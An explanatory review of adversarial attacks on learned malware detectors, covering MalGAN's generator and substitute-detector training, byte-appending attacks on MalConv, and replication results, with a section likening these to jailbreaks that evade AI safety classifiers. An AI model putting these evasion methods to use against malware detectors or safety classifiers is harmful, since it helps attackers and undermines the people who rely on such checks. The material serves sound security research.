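# Generated attacks on learned malware detectors, and what they imply for AI safety classifiers

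## How learned malware detectors work and how they can be fooled

Malware is software written to do harm, for example by stealing data or by locking files until the victim pays. A malware detector examines a program and labels it malicious or benign. Many detectors now do this with a classifier, a statistical model trained on large collections of harmful and harmless programs. These classifiers do well on ordinary files, but an attacker can often alter a harmful program so that it still does its damage but is labeled benign. Since 2017, researchers have built neural networks that produce such alterations automatically. AI companies use classifiers of the same general type to screen users' requests and the models' responses, so these classifiers may have the same weakness.

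### From a program to a verdict

Older antivirus products relied on signatures, which are patterns that analysts extracted from known malware. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a signature database recognises only malware that someone has already collected and confirmed. This is a serious limit, because the security company Kaspersky counted an average of about 467,000 malicious files a day in 2024 (cited in Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026, *Bytes to Threats*). A learned detector looks for patterns that many malicious programs share, so it may catch malware that no analyst has seen.

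*Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the general procedure. Engineers first train a model on files with known labels, adjusting its parameters (its internal numbers) to make the average error on those files as small as they can. To classify a program *x*, software converts it into a list of numbers, from which the trained model computes a score *f(x)* between 0 and 1. The score can be read roughly as the probability that the program is malicious. The detector labels the program malicious if *f(x)* ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold.

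The known labels mostly come from other detectors. In EMBER2024, a public dataset of 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and benign if none did on a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared.

Two rates measure how well a detector works. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious programs it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless programs it flags. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless programs, and that with a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags 970 malicious and 300 harmless ones. Its detection rate is 97% and its false-positive rate is 3%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 without changing the model might lower those counts to 920 and 50, for rates of 92% and 0.5%.

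A detection rate means little by itself, since a detector that flags everything catches all malware. Researchers usually fix the false-positive rate, often at 1%, and report the detection rate at that point. On a network with 100,000 harmless files, a 1% false-positive rate means 1,000 of them are flagged. The benchmark detector that Joyce and colleagues trained caught 94.48% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, but they note that practical work often requires a rate below 0.1%.

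A detector with a low average error rate can also fail often on particular kinds of files. Eljamal and Hendawi tested a detector that wrongly flagged 253 of 13,022 benign files, or 1.94%, but its false-positive rate was 14.24% among files whose bytes looked almost random, as compressed or encrypted data do. Joyce and colleagues found a similar weakness in detecting malware. They mixed benign files with 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had at first missed, then measured how well the benchmark detector ranked the malicious files above the benign ones. It scored 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 in a similar test on malware from families absent from its training data.

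### Feature lists and raw bytes

Detectors differ in how they turn a program into numbers. In a feature-based detector, people choose which properties of the program to record. Drebin, a detector for Android apps that Li and colleagues use as an example, records a 1 or a 0 for each item on a long list: whether the app requests permission to send text messages, whether it calls the system function that reads the phone's identity number, whether its code contains a particular network address. A linear model then gives each item a weight and adds up the weights of those present. The current EMBER format for Windows programs also uses features chosen by people. It records 2,568 numbers per file, including the sizes of the file's parts, counts of informative text strings and details of any digital signature.

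Well-chosen features can help a detector stay accurate as malware changes. *The Role of Domain-Specific Features in Malware Detection* (2026) reports a test of a macOS malware detector with and without features specific to macOS, such as the functions a program calls and the state of its certificates. At a 1% false-positive rate, the full detector caught 98.50% of malware and the version without the macOS features caught 96.68%. The gap was wider on newer files, where the full detector caught 99.50% and the other version caught 90.62%.

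Detectors that use hand-chosen features need experts to select the features, write the software that extracts them and keep it working, even though malware often breaks the rules of the file format. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, a neural network designed to avoid this work. MalConv, the best-known byte-level detector, takes in the raw bytes of a file, up to about two million of them, and learns which patterns matter.

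The network classifies a file in four steps. It first replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers, because byte values are not meaningful as quantities (byte 65 is no more similar to byte 66 than to byte 200). Next, 128 filters pass over the file in windows of 500 bytes, each responding to a pattern learned in training. The network then keeps only each filter's strongest response from anywhere in the file. The last layers combine these responses into a probability that the file is malicious, and the usual threshold is 0.5. The third step matters most for detection because, when someone plants malicious code in an otherwise normal program, nearly all of the file is harmless, and averaging the responses over the whole file would hide the few that indicate malware.

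With two million training files, MalConv reached an accuracy of 94.0% on one test set and 90.9% on another from a different source, with errors on malicious and benign files weighted equally. A much simpler model, which checks for specific short byte sequences, scored 82.6% and 91.6%. *Zipf-Gramming* (Raff, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of this simpler type that has run for several years inside the US federal government as a first filter, because it is small, cannot crash on a malformed file and returns a result within ten milliseconds.

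By 2026, byte-level detectors could match feature-based ones on files like those in their training data, but most did worse on later files and on files altered to evade detection. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detectors, and the winner was feature-based. MalConv, a byte-level detector, equalled it on the initial test, where both scored 0.99 out of 1. On later files MalConv scored 0.52 and the winner 0.78, and on altered files MalConv scored 0.18 and the winner 0.80. Another byte-level network came a close second overall, however, and the comparison left out transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In a test by Eljamal and Hendawi, a transformer reached 98.35% accuracy and beat two older byte-level designs.

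### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it, even though it still has the property the classifier should detect. Researchers first studied the problem in images, where a slight change to the pixels can make a classifier label a Persian cat as a lionfish. Programs are harder to alter because a program with a few changed bytes may not start. According to Ling and colleagues, an altered malicious program must remain a valid file, run, and still do its harm. In the notation above, the attacker wants a program *x′* that behaves like *x* but has a score *f(x′)* below τ.

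Such programs exist because a classifier learns features that tend to accompany malicious behavior, rather than the behavior itself. In the macOS data, about 65% of the benign programs had a certificate chain that Apple had validated, compared with about 3% of the malicious ones. A missing certificate is therefore an excellent clue, even though it does no harm itself. This clue is hard to fake, but an attacker can change some others with almost no effort, lowering the score without changing what the program does. High accuracy on a test set gives little protection against this, because the test files weren't created by searching for this particular model's mistakes.

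How an attacker searches depends on what the attacker can see. White-box attackers have the model's parameters, so they can compute the gradient, which gives the effect on the score of a small change to each number in the input. They can use it to choose which changes to make. Black-box attackers see only the classifier's output, which may be a score or just a label. They can submit many variants and keep the changes that lower the score, but this takes many queries, which a defender may notice or limit.

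Black-box attackers can also rely on transfer, which means that an adversarial example made against one model often fools another. This is unsurprising, since two models trained on similar files for the same task are likely to pick up many of the same clues. An attacker can train a classifier, called a substitute detector, to copy the verdicts of the hidden one. Because the attacker has the substitute's parameters, they can attack it as a white-box target and then try the results on the real detector. In their survey of the field, Li and colleagues conclude that such attacks depend critically on knowing which features the defender uses, and they advise defenders to keep the feature list secret.

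Most of this research tests attacks against a single classifier, but commercial products use several layers of defence. Outsiders can only infer the details, but *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical arrangement. The product first checks a file against signatures, which takes hundredths of a second. A learned model then examines the file without running it, in a fraction of a second. If the model's result is uncertain, a third stage runs the program in an isolated environment for several seconds and classifies its behaviour. An adversarial example that fools the second stage may still match a signature or be detected by its behaviour when it runs. However, a file that the second stage classifies as benign with high confidence never reaches the third. Skipping the third stage saves a great deal of computing, but the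 paper found that it also increases the attack surface.

### Generative adversarial networks

Searching for adversarial examples one at a time is slow. The alternative is to train a network that turns them out in quantity, and the usual starting point is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced as a way to produce realistic samples of data such as images. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator *G* takes a list of random numbers *z* and turns it into a sample *G(z)*. The discriminator *D* takes a sample and estimates the probability that it came from the real data and not from the generator. Both train on one objective, which the discriminator tries to make as large as possible and the generator as small as possible:

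$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average. The first term averages over real samples *x* and reaches its maximum, zero, when the discriminator gives every real sample a probability of 1. The second averages over generated samples and reaches zero when the discriminator gives every one of them a probability of 0. A perfect discriminator would therefore raise the whole expression to zero. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing samples that the discriminator gives a high probability of being real.

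Training alternates between the two networks, so each improvement in one makes the other's task harder. If the generated samples become indistinguishable from real ones, the discriminator can do no better than output ½ for every sample, and the expression equals 2 log ½, or about −1.39. In theory, training converges to this point, but in practice it may not. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the proof of convergence assumes each network can change its whole strategy freely. Real networks can only adjust their parameters, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

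MalGAN, a 2017 attack on malware detectors, replaces the discriminator with a substitute detector. The generator therefore learns to produce examples that this detector labels benign, rather than examples that look real.

### Classifiers that guard AI models

A safety classifier does roughly the same job for conversations with an AI model as a malware detector does for files. It reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, scores the text for harmfulness, and blocks or flags it when the score reaches a threshold. It is meant to stop things like instructions for making weapons, and its false positives are harmless questions, perhaps from a chemistry student, that go unanswered. Developers train it on labelled examples, and in some cases, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a language model writes most of them. People look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an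 AI model that get past its safeguards. To beat a safety classifier, a jailbreak has to look harmless to the classifier and still draw a harmful answer from the model, just as altered malware has to fool the detector and still run. A request can be reworded more freely than machine code can be altered, because one wrong byte can stop a program from running.

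## How MalGAN works and what its experiments showed

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, introduced MalGAN, a pair of neural networks that changes the feature list of a malicious program until a malware detector labels it benign. They designed it for an attacker who knows which features the detector records, but not what kind of model it uses or what its parameters are. The attacker can submit programs to the detector and see whether it labels each one malicious or benign, but can't see a score. The attacker also needs collections of both malicious and harmless programs.

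### How the generator alters a feature list

MalGAN represents a program as a list *m* of ones and zeros. In the experiments, the list had 160 entries, each recording whether the program calls a particular operating system function, such as the one that writes data to a file. These functions make up the system's application programming interface (API), so researchers call the entries API features.

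The generator takes *m* and a short list *z* of random numbers between 0 and 1. The random numbers let it produce many altered versions of the same program. Its output *o* has one number between 0 and 1 for each feature. Numbers above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0, which gives a list *o′* of features to add. The altered list *m′* contains every feature in *m* or *o′*.

MalGAN's generator can add features but never remove them, because removing a feature means removing a function call that the malware may need. A program that can no longer call the file-writing function, for example, can't write files and may crash. An extra call is less likely to break the program, which can ignore the result.

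Rounding to 0 or 1 causes a difficulty in training, because the generator learns from gradients. If an output moves from 0.70 to 0.71, the rounded value stays at 1 and the score doesn't change at all. The gradient is then zero, and the generator gets no information about which way to adjust. During training, Hu and Tan therefore skip the rounding and use

$$G(m, z) = \max(m, o)$$

where the maximum applies to each feature separately. If the program already has a feature, the maximum is 1 whatever the generator outputs, so no gradient passes through. If the program lacks the feature, the maximum equals the generator's output, and the gradient passes through unchanged. The generator thus receives gradients only for the features it is free to add.

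### A toy example with five features

Take an invented detector that looks at five abstract features. It computes a weighted sum

$$s = -0.5 + 2x_1 + 1.5x_2 - x_3 - 2.5x_4 + 0.5x_5$$

and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It labels a program malicious if the score is at least 0.5. The program in this example has features 1 and 2 only, and the generator outputs the five numbers in the fourth column.

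| Feature | Weight | Original *m* | Generator output *o* | In training, max(*m*, *o*) | Final *m′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.95** | | **0.54** | **0.38** |

Before the change, *s* is −0.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 3, which gives a score of 0.95, and the detector labels the program malicious. The generator adds features 3 and 4. This lowers *s* to 3 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the score to 0.38, so the label changes to benign. Features 1 and 2, which made the program look malicious, are still there. Deleting both would also have lowered the score to 0.38, but the program might have stopped working.

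The fifth column shows what the generator learns from. The unrounded list scores 0.54. Raising output 3 or 4 would lower that score, and output 4 has two and a half times the effect of output 3. Raising output 5 would increase it. The next training step therefore pushes outputs 3 and 4 closer to 1 and output 5 closer to 0. Outputs 1 and 2 don't affect the score because the program already has those features.

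### The substitute detector and the training loop

In the toy example, the attacker had the detector's gradients. MalGAN must instead use the gradients of its second network, the substitute detector, because the real detector is hidden and may have no useful gradients, as with decision trees. The substitute takes a feature list *x* and outputs *D(x)*, its estimate of the probability that the program is malicious.

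The substitute trains on the generator's altered examples and on harmless programs from the attacker's collection. Its labels are the hidden detector's verdicts, including the wrong ones. If the hidden detector labels an altered malicious program benign, the substitute must learn to label it benign too. It doesn't need to be good at finding malware, only to make the same mistakes as the detector it copies. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

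$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in BB_{\text{benign}}}[\log(1 - D(x))] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in BB_{\text{malware}}}[\log D(x)]$$

Here *BB*<sub>benign</sub> is the set of programs that the hidden (black-box) detector labelled benign, and *BB*<sub>malware</sub> is the set it labelled malicious. The loss is small when the substitute's output matches the detector's labels. If the detector labels a program malicious and the substitute gives it a 0.9 probability of being malicious, that program contributes −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If the substitute's probability were 0.1, the program would contribute about 2.30.

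The generator has a loss of its own:

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{m \in S_{\text{malware}},\, z}\,[\log D(G(m, z))]$$

*S*<sub>malware</sub> is the attacker's whole malware collection, including any programs the hidden detector labels benign. The loss falls as the substitute gives the altered programs a lower probability of being malicious. To the extent that the substitute copies the hidden detector accurately, the hidden detector also becomes less likely to flag them.

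Training repeats five steps:

1. Take a small batch of malicious programs and generate an altered version of each.
2. Take a batch of harmless programs.
3. Submit both batches to the hidden detector and record its verdicts.
4. Adjust the substitute to lower *L*<sub>D</sub>.
5. Adjust the generator to lower *L*<sub>G</sub>.

The relationship between the two networks is quite different from that in an ordinary GAN. There, when a generated sample passes for real, training pushes the discriminator to reject samples like it. In MalGAN, when an altered program gets past the hidden detector, training pushes the substitute to accept programs like it. The generator and the substitute work together, and their common opponent is the hidden detector, which stays the same throughout this process. (Hu and Tan also tried retraining the hidden detector on MalGAN's output, an experiment that a later section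 covers.)

### Detection before and after the attack

Hu and Tan downloaded 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, from a program-sharing website. They trained six detectors as targets for the attack. Two of these, logistic regression and a support vector machine, classify a program by a weighted sum of its features, much like the toy detector. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and a random forest combines many such trees. The fifth detector was a small neural network, and the sixth combined the outputs of the other five by vote.

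In one version of the experiment, Hu and Tan trained MalGAN and each detector on the same 80% of the programs and tested the attack on the remaining 20%. The six detectors caught between 92.27% and 95.64% of the unaltered malware in the test set. After MalGAN altered the feature lists, the random forest caught 0.19%, the decision tree caught 0.16%, and the other four caught none.

An attacker is unlikely to have exactly the defender's training data, so Hu and Tan ran a second version in which MalGAN and the detector each trained on a separate 40% of the programs. The attack worked almost as well. Detection rates on the test set were between 91.81% and 94.95% before the attack, and fell to 2.11% for the decision tree, 0.80% for the random forest, and 0.01% or less for the other detectors. Hu and Tan expect real cases to lie somewhere between the two versions, because attackers and antivirus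 companies both collect programs from public sources and their collections overlap.

The small differences between detectors are consistent with MalGAN's design. The substitute is a neural network, so it can closely copy logistic regression, the support vector machine and the small neural network, which all resemble it. Trees divide programs up differently and are harder to copy, but a 2% detection rate is still of little use to a defender.

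The paper reports detection rates but not false-positive rates, so readers can't tell how many harmless programs these detectors flagged while catching 92% to 96% of the malware. They also can't tell whether a stricter threshold would have caught some of the altered programs without raising too many false alarms.

### Comparison with an earlier gradient method

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack earlier than MalGAN that also adds features to malware. Its targets were neural networks trained on a collection of 129,013 Android apps with about 545,000 possible features. The attack is white-box. It computes the gradient of the detector's output, adds the one feature that most increases the probability of a benign label, and repeats until the label changes or it has made 20 additions. To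 avoid breaking the app, it adds features only to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and the permissions it wants. Depending on the network, the attack succeeded on 35% to 84% of the malicious apps that the network had caught before.

Hu and Tan point out that MalGAN gets detection close to zero with less knowledge of the detector, but their figures aren't really comparable with those of Grosse and colleagues, who allowed at most 20 additions to lists with hundreds of thousands of possible entries. MalGAN has no such limit, and nothing in its loss discourages additions, so it could in principle switch on most of the 160 features if that helped.

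Hu and Tan ran a more informative, direct test on their own data, adapting the gradient method to attack a hidden random forest. They trained a substitute neural network on the original training programs and followed its gradients, adding features until the label changed or none were left to add. The forest still caught 90.96% of the altered malware in the test set, compared with about 95% before alteration. The substitute had learned to imitate the forest on ordinary programs, but after several additions the altered programs looked unlike anything in its training data, and its predictions on them no longer matched the forest's.

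Hu and Tan then retrained the substitute after every round of additions, using the altered programs and the forest's new verdicts on them. This cut detection substantially on the training programs, to 46.18%, but it did not improve the attack on the test set, where the forest still caught 90.12%.

Hu and Tan attribute MalGAN's success to the greater flexibility of a generator network. A simpler explanation for why it carried over to new programs may be that MalGAN trains one generator on tens of thousands of programs, which favours additions that work for most of them. The gradient method works out separate additions for each program, so an error in the substitute can mislead it every time. Hu and Tan didn't test this explanation. They also compared the methods on only one type of detector, and their gradient method was their own adaptation of an attack designed for a different setting.

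### Weaker results in later re-runs

Two other groups have since run MalGAN on their own data, and neither got detection close to zero for every detector. *LSGAN-AT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2021) used about 6,000 programs and 128 API features, and *Mal-D2GAN* (Hoang, Pham and Bui, 2025) used 20,000 programs and 160 features. The table gives the percentage of altered malware that each detector still caught. A dash means the group did not report a result for that detector. The figures for Hu and Tan come from the version with shared training data.

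| Detector | Hu and Tan | Wang and colleagues | Hoang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.00 | 14.96 | 0.43 |
| Support vector machine | 0.00 | 65.69 | 5.20 |
| Decision tree | 0.16 | 12.41 | 6.33 |
| Random forest | 0.19 | – | 31.80 |
| Small neural network | 0.00 | 36.50 | 37.15 |
| AdaBoost | – | 30.66 | 15.93 |
| Gradient boosting | – | 10.22 | 51.33 |
| Nearest neighbours | – | 73.72 | 61.31 |

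AdaBoost and gradient boosting both combine many small models, each trained to focus on the errors of the earlier ones. A nearest-neighbours detector gives a program the label of the most similar programs in its training data.

Both groups were promoting a rival to MalGAN, so they had little reason to make it perform as well as it could. Hoang and colleagues trained it for only 20 passes over the data, while Hu and Tan allowed up to 100 and kept the most successful version. Hu and Tan's attack on a random forest needed about 40 passes to bring detection near zero, so short training may explain some of the gap. It explains the results of Wang and colleagues less convincingly, because the losses in their copy of MalGAN had settled after about 20 passes.

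The results also differed between the two re-runs. The support vector machine caught 66% of the altered malware in one and 5% in the other, while gradient boosting caught 10% and 51%. This suggests that MalGAN's success depends heavily on the data and the details of training. Only the nearest-neighbours detector, a type Hu and Tan had not tested, did comparatively well in both. Still, the attack seriously weakened every detector in both re-runs. The same detectors had caught more than 93% of the malware before it was altered, and even the nearest-neighbours detector lost about a quarter of its detections in the better of its two re-runs.

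### Known features

MalGAN's attacker knows exactly which features the hidden detector uses, so researchers disagree on what to call the attack. Ling and colleagues class it as black-box because the attacker sees only the detector's labels. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) calls it grey-box because the attacker has partial knowledge of the detector.

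Hu and Tan defend the assumption by arguing that an attacker could alter test programs and watch whether the verdict changes. That might well reveal that a detector uses API calls, but it is much harder to see how it would reveal the complete list. In the experiments, the attacker and the detector used the same 160 features. Labaca Castro, Schmitt and Dreo Rodosek, in *Training GANs to Generate Adversarial Examples Against Malware Classification*, consider this a strong assumption that has little to do with real cases. According to Ling and colleagues, a 2019 successor, Improved MalGAN, gave the attacker and the detector different API lists to be more realistic.

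The feature list was also short and contained only one kind of feature. Labaca Castro and colleagues doubt that changing API features alone would be enough to get past real malware classifiers. The 2020 survey describes an attack that used 2,381 features from an earlier version of the EMBER dataset, including details such as a file's timestamp. There is some evidence that the number of features matters. Dunmore (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Malware Detection*, describes a later attack that used short sequences from the program as features. Detection of the altered examples rose as the attacker and defender both used more features.

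### Free verdicts

Every round of MalGAN's training needs new verdicts from the detector, because the generator keeps producing new altered programs. Hu and Tan don't say how many verdicts they used, but their figures allow a rough estimate. When MalGAN and the detector shared training data, MalGAN trained on about 108,000 programs, about 32,000 of them malicious. If each pass altered every malicious program once, the roughly 40 passes needed against the random forest would have taken about 1.3 million verdicts on altered programs.

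Whether an attacker can make that many queries depends on where the detector runs. If customers install the antivirus software on their own computers, an attacker can run it on a private machine as often as they like without the company noticing. According to the 2020 survey, attackers may have to pay for each query to a detector that runs on the company's servers, and the service could stop answering if a large number of queries from one computer looks suspicious.

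The company can also look for the attack itself. In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) built a system that examines the recent sequence of queries from all users together, so that spreading an attack over several accounts doesn't hide it. The system cut the success rate of attacks that repeatedly modify a program and resubmit it by more than 80%. Rashid and Such did not test MalGAN, whose queries come from thousands of different programs and might look less alike. They argue, however, that ordinary limits on the number of queries would make training a substitute detector less practical.

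### No working files

MalGAN altered lists of features, not the bytes of programs. Hu and Tan never turned an altered list back into a program file, so they could not check that the program still worked and did harm. Later accounts sometimes get this wrong. Dunmore's survey, for instance, describes MalGAN as attacking with Windows program files and gives this as one reason for its success. *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes it as an attack on feature lists, with no demonstrated way to make the same changes to a real program.

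The rule against removing features makes it plausible that the malware would still work, but doesn't guarantee it, because some added calls can harm the program. The 2020 survey raises this problem with another attack by Hu and Tan, which inserts calls into the recorded sequence of a program's actions. If an inserted call ends the program, the malware may shut down before it has done anything. The same could happen with MalGAN if that call were among the features it can add.

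How hard it would be to build the file also depends on how the detector gets its feature list. Some detectors read the API functions that a file declares it will use, so an attacker may only need to add a declaration. Others run the program and record the calls it makes, so the program has to make the added calls. Hu and Tan don't specify which kind they had in mind. Ling and colleagues later listed MalGAN's target as the first kind, while Wang and colleagues listed it as the second.

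The 2020 survey judged MalGAN infeasible in real life because there was no working file, but that judgment is too strong for the general approach. Dautartas and colleagues used a different kind of generator to choose which API functions real malware files would declare, and the number of VirusTotal antivirus engines that flagged them fell by 54.5% on average.

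## From feature lists to the bytes of a working file

MalGAN produces a list of features, but an attacker needs a program that runs. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the problem space, which is the set of real objects such as program files, from the feature space, which is the set of number lists that a classifier works on. By their count, only about 40 of the more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years dealt with malware, and many of those worked only in the feature space.

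### Why a feature list is not a file

Let φ(*z*) be the feature list that a detector extracts from a file *z*. Extraction cannot be reversed, because many files share the same list and some lists match no working file. An attacker may therefore know which list would fool the detector but not how to build a working program that produces it. The gradient is of limited help, because it shows which features to change but not which edits to the file would change them.

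Edits also have side effects. Suppose the attacker wants to move the features from *x* = φ(*z*) to *x* + δ. The edited file *z′* will usually have the features

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta$$

where η stands for changes that the attacker didn't want but couldn't avoid. A new function call, for example, needs valid arguments and may need a library that the program didn't use before, and the detector may record those too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They can lower the score or raise it.

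Even a small side effect can undo an attack. In the toy example of the previous section, adding features 3 and 4 lowered the weighted sum *s* to −0.5, which was enough for a benign label. If the edits that add those two features also add feature 5, which has a weight of +0.5, *s* rises to 0 and the score to exactly 0.5, so the detector labels the program malicious again.

An attack on a real file has to meet four kinds of constraint. Software must be able to make the edits automatically, which often means adding things rather than removing them. The program must still behave as it did before. It should look ordinary to an analyst who opens it. The changes must also survive any clean-up before classification, such as the removal of code that the program never uses. Pierazzi and colleagues fault the Android attack by Grosse and colleagues on this last point, because a defender could find and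 ignore permissions that an app requests but never uses.

Unchanged behaviour is the hardest of these to verify, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Dasgupta and Osman, 2021) describes two ways to handle this. Some researchers make only the kinds of change that should not affect behaviour. Others run each altered program in an isolated environment and discard it if it no longer does what the original did. Running the program gives better evidence, but it is slow, and some malware stays inactive when it detects a test environment.

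Pierazzi and colleagues proved that if no permitted change to the feature list fools the detector, no permitted edit to the file will either, so a successful feature-space attack is necessary. They also proved that it is sufficient for producing a working file that evades the detector if the attacker knows, for every permitted change to the features, a valid edit that produces exactly that change. Images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but programs rarely do. Hu and Tan showed that the feature-space attack is easy for nearly all of their malware, but their experiments don't show whether the condition for sufficiency holds.

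Attackers can still sometimes turn a change in features into a working file. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that adds pieces of code from harmless Android apps to malicious ones, and tested it on a collection of 170,000 apps. The attack evaded both Drebin, an Android detector that uses a linear model, and a version hardened against such attacks, taking a few minutes per app on average. However, their attacker knew everything about the detector, including its parameters and training data.

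### Attacks on byte-level detectors and commercial engines

Byte-level detectors remove part of the attacker's difficulty. MalConv reads the file itself, so changing its input changes the file, and the attacker only has to make sure the program still works.

*Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018) used gradients to choose bytes to add to malicious files. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Based Malware Binaries Detection with GAN* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) trained a generator, GAPGAN, to write the added bytes. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (Ebrahimi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) generated the added bytes with MalRNN, a language model that predicts bytes instead of words. *MalFox* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) used a GAN to choose among three ready-made transformations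 of a whole file. The four studies differ considerably in what they assume and what they checked.

| Study | Target | What the attacker sees | Were the altered files run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolosnjaji and colleagues | MalConv | Everything, including parameters | No run reported |
| Yuan and colleagues (GAPGAN) | MalConv and four other byte-level networks | Labels only | No run reported |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues (MalRNN) | MalConv and two other byte-level networks | Labels only | Yes, through VirusTotal's behaviour reports |
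| Zhong and colleagues (MalFox) | 82 antivirus engines on VirusTotal | Labels only | No run reported |

Kolosnjaji and colleagues added bytes to 200 malicious files. With 10,000 added bytes, less than 1% of what the network reads, 60% of the files evaded MalConv. The same number of random bytes had almost no effect, which rules out the explanation that any extra material confuses the detector. In one example the study examines, the attack used a small group of byte values over and over.

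Their copy of MalConv was weaker than the original, though. They trained it on about 6,600 files, while Raff and colleagues had used two million, and it read only half as many bytes of each file. It caught about 85% of unaltered malware on average. Kolosnjaji and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller dataset and shorter input may have made evasion easier.

GAPGAN needs no access to the target detector's parameters because, like MalGAN, it trains its generator against a substitute detector. The generator produces continuous numbers, but a file can hold only whole byte values, so rounding erases small but useful changes. When Yuan and colleagues corrected for this during training, the attack's success rate on one of their datasets rose from 46% to 73%.

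GAPGAN is best known for evading MalConv 100% of the time with additions only 2.5% as long as the data the detector reads. Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues (2023) repeat that figure in their review, *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection*, without mentioning that it comes from the easiest of four datasets, the one with the shortest files. The table shows the percentage of previously detected malware that evaded MalConv. The first column gives the length of the addition, measured the same way as above, and the headings give the average size of the malicious files.

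| Added bytes | 52 KB | 81 KB | 118 KB | 126 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64.66 | 6.28 | 4.13 | 2.15 |
| 2.5% | 100.00 | 36.10 | 30.99 | 18.14 |
| 5% | 100.00 | 77.78 | 53.49 | 43.27 |
| 10% | 100.00 | 98.21 | 76.88 | 72.89 |
| 20% | 100.00 | 100.00 | 87.41 | 88.95 |

On the other three datasets, additions of 2.5% let 18% to 36% of the files evade detection. Yuan and colleagues suggest that short files are easier to disguise because the added bytes make up more of them. They also trained a separate copy of MalConv for each dataset, so differences between the detectors may explain some of the gap. GAPGAN still evaded detection most of the time once the additions reached 10%, a less striking result than the one people usually quote.

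Ebrahimi and colleagues trained MalRNN's neural network only on harmless programs, using 4,329 files from a clean Windows installation, so that it would produce bytes resembling those of ordinary software. The attack adds these bytes to a malicious file, submits the file to the detector, and tries again if the detector still flags it. It uses the detector's answers only to decide when to stop, not to train the network. During training, the number of attempts needed per file fell from around 20 to around eight, presumably because the network was getting better at imitating harmless programs.

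In the comparison below, each method could enlarge a file by up to 40%, far more than in the other two byte-level studies. NonNeg is a variant of MalConv with restricted weights, and ConvNet is a deeper network from the antivirus company Avast. The figures are the percentages of malicious files that evaded detection.

| Added content | MalConv | NonNeg | ConvNet | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
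| Random bytes | 12.29 | 0.67 | 33.95 | under 2 |
| Material from harmless programs | 39.43 | 96.04 | 36.64 | 8.51 |
| Bytes chosen by trial, using the detector's score | 69.54 | 95.45 | 40.03 | 22.86 |
| MalRNN | 73.24 | 99.97 | 72.03 | 38.78 |

The last column, the most useful to a defender, shows that MalRNN fooled all three detectors with the same file only 39% of the time, although it fooled each one on its own at least 72% of the time. Different networks evidently have partly different weaknesses, even when they all read raw bytes.

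Of the four studies, this one also has the best evidence that the altered malware still worked. VirusTotal's behaviour reports describe what a program does when it runs, including its network connections and the files it opens. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the reports for the original and altered versions and counted an attack as successful only if the key parts matched. They first discarded the malware that already didn't work, which they said was more than 90% of their original collection.

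MalFox had the most realistic target, the antivirus engines on VirusTotal. Zhong and colleagues trained it on the engines' verdicts and tested it on 1,000 malicious programs. On average, 68.8% of the engines (about 56 of 82) flagged an original program, and 29.7% (about 24) flagged its altered version. Every altered program was still flagged by at least 15 engines.

### How much the GAN contributes

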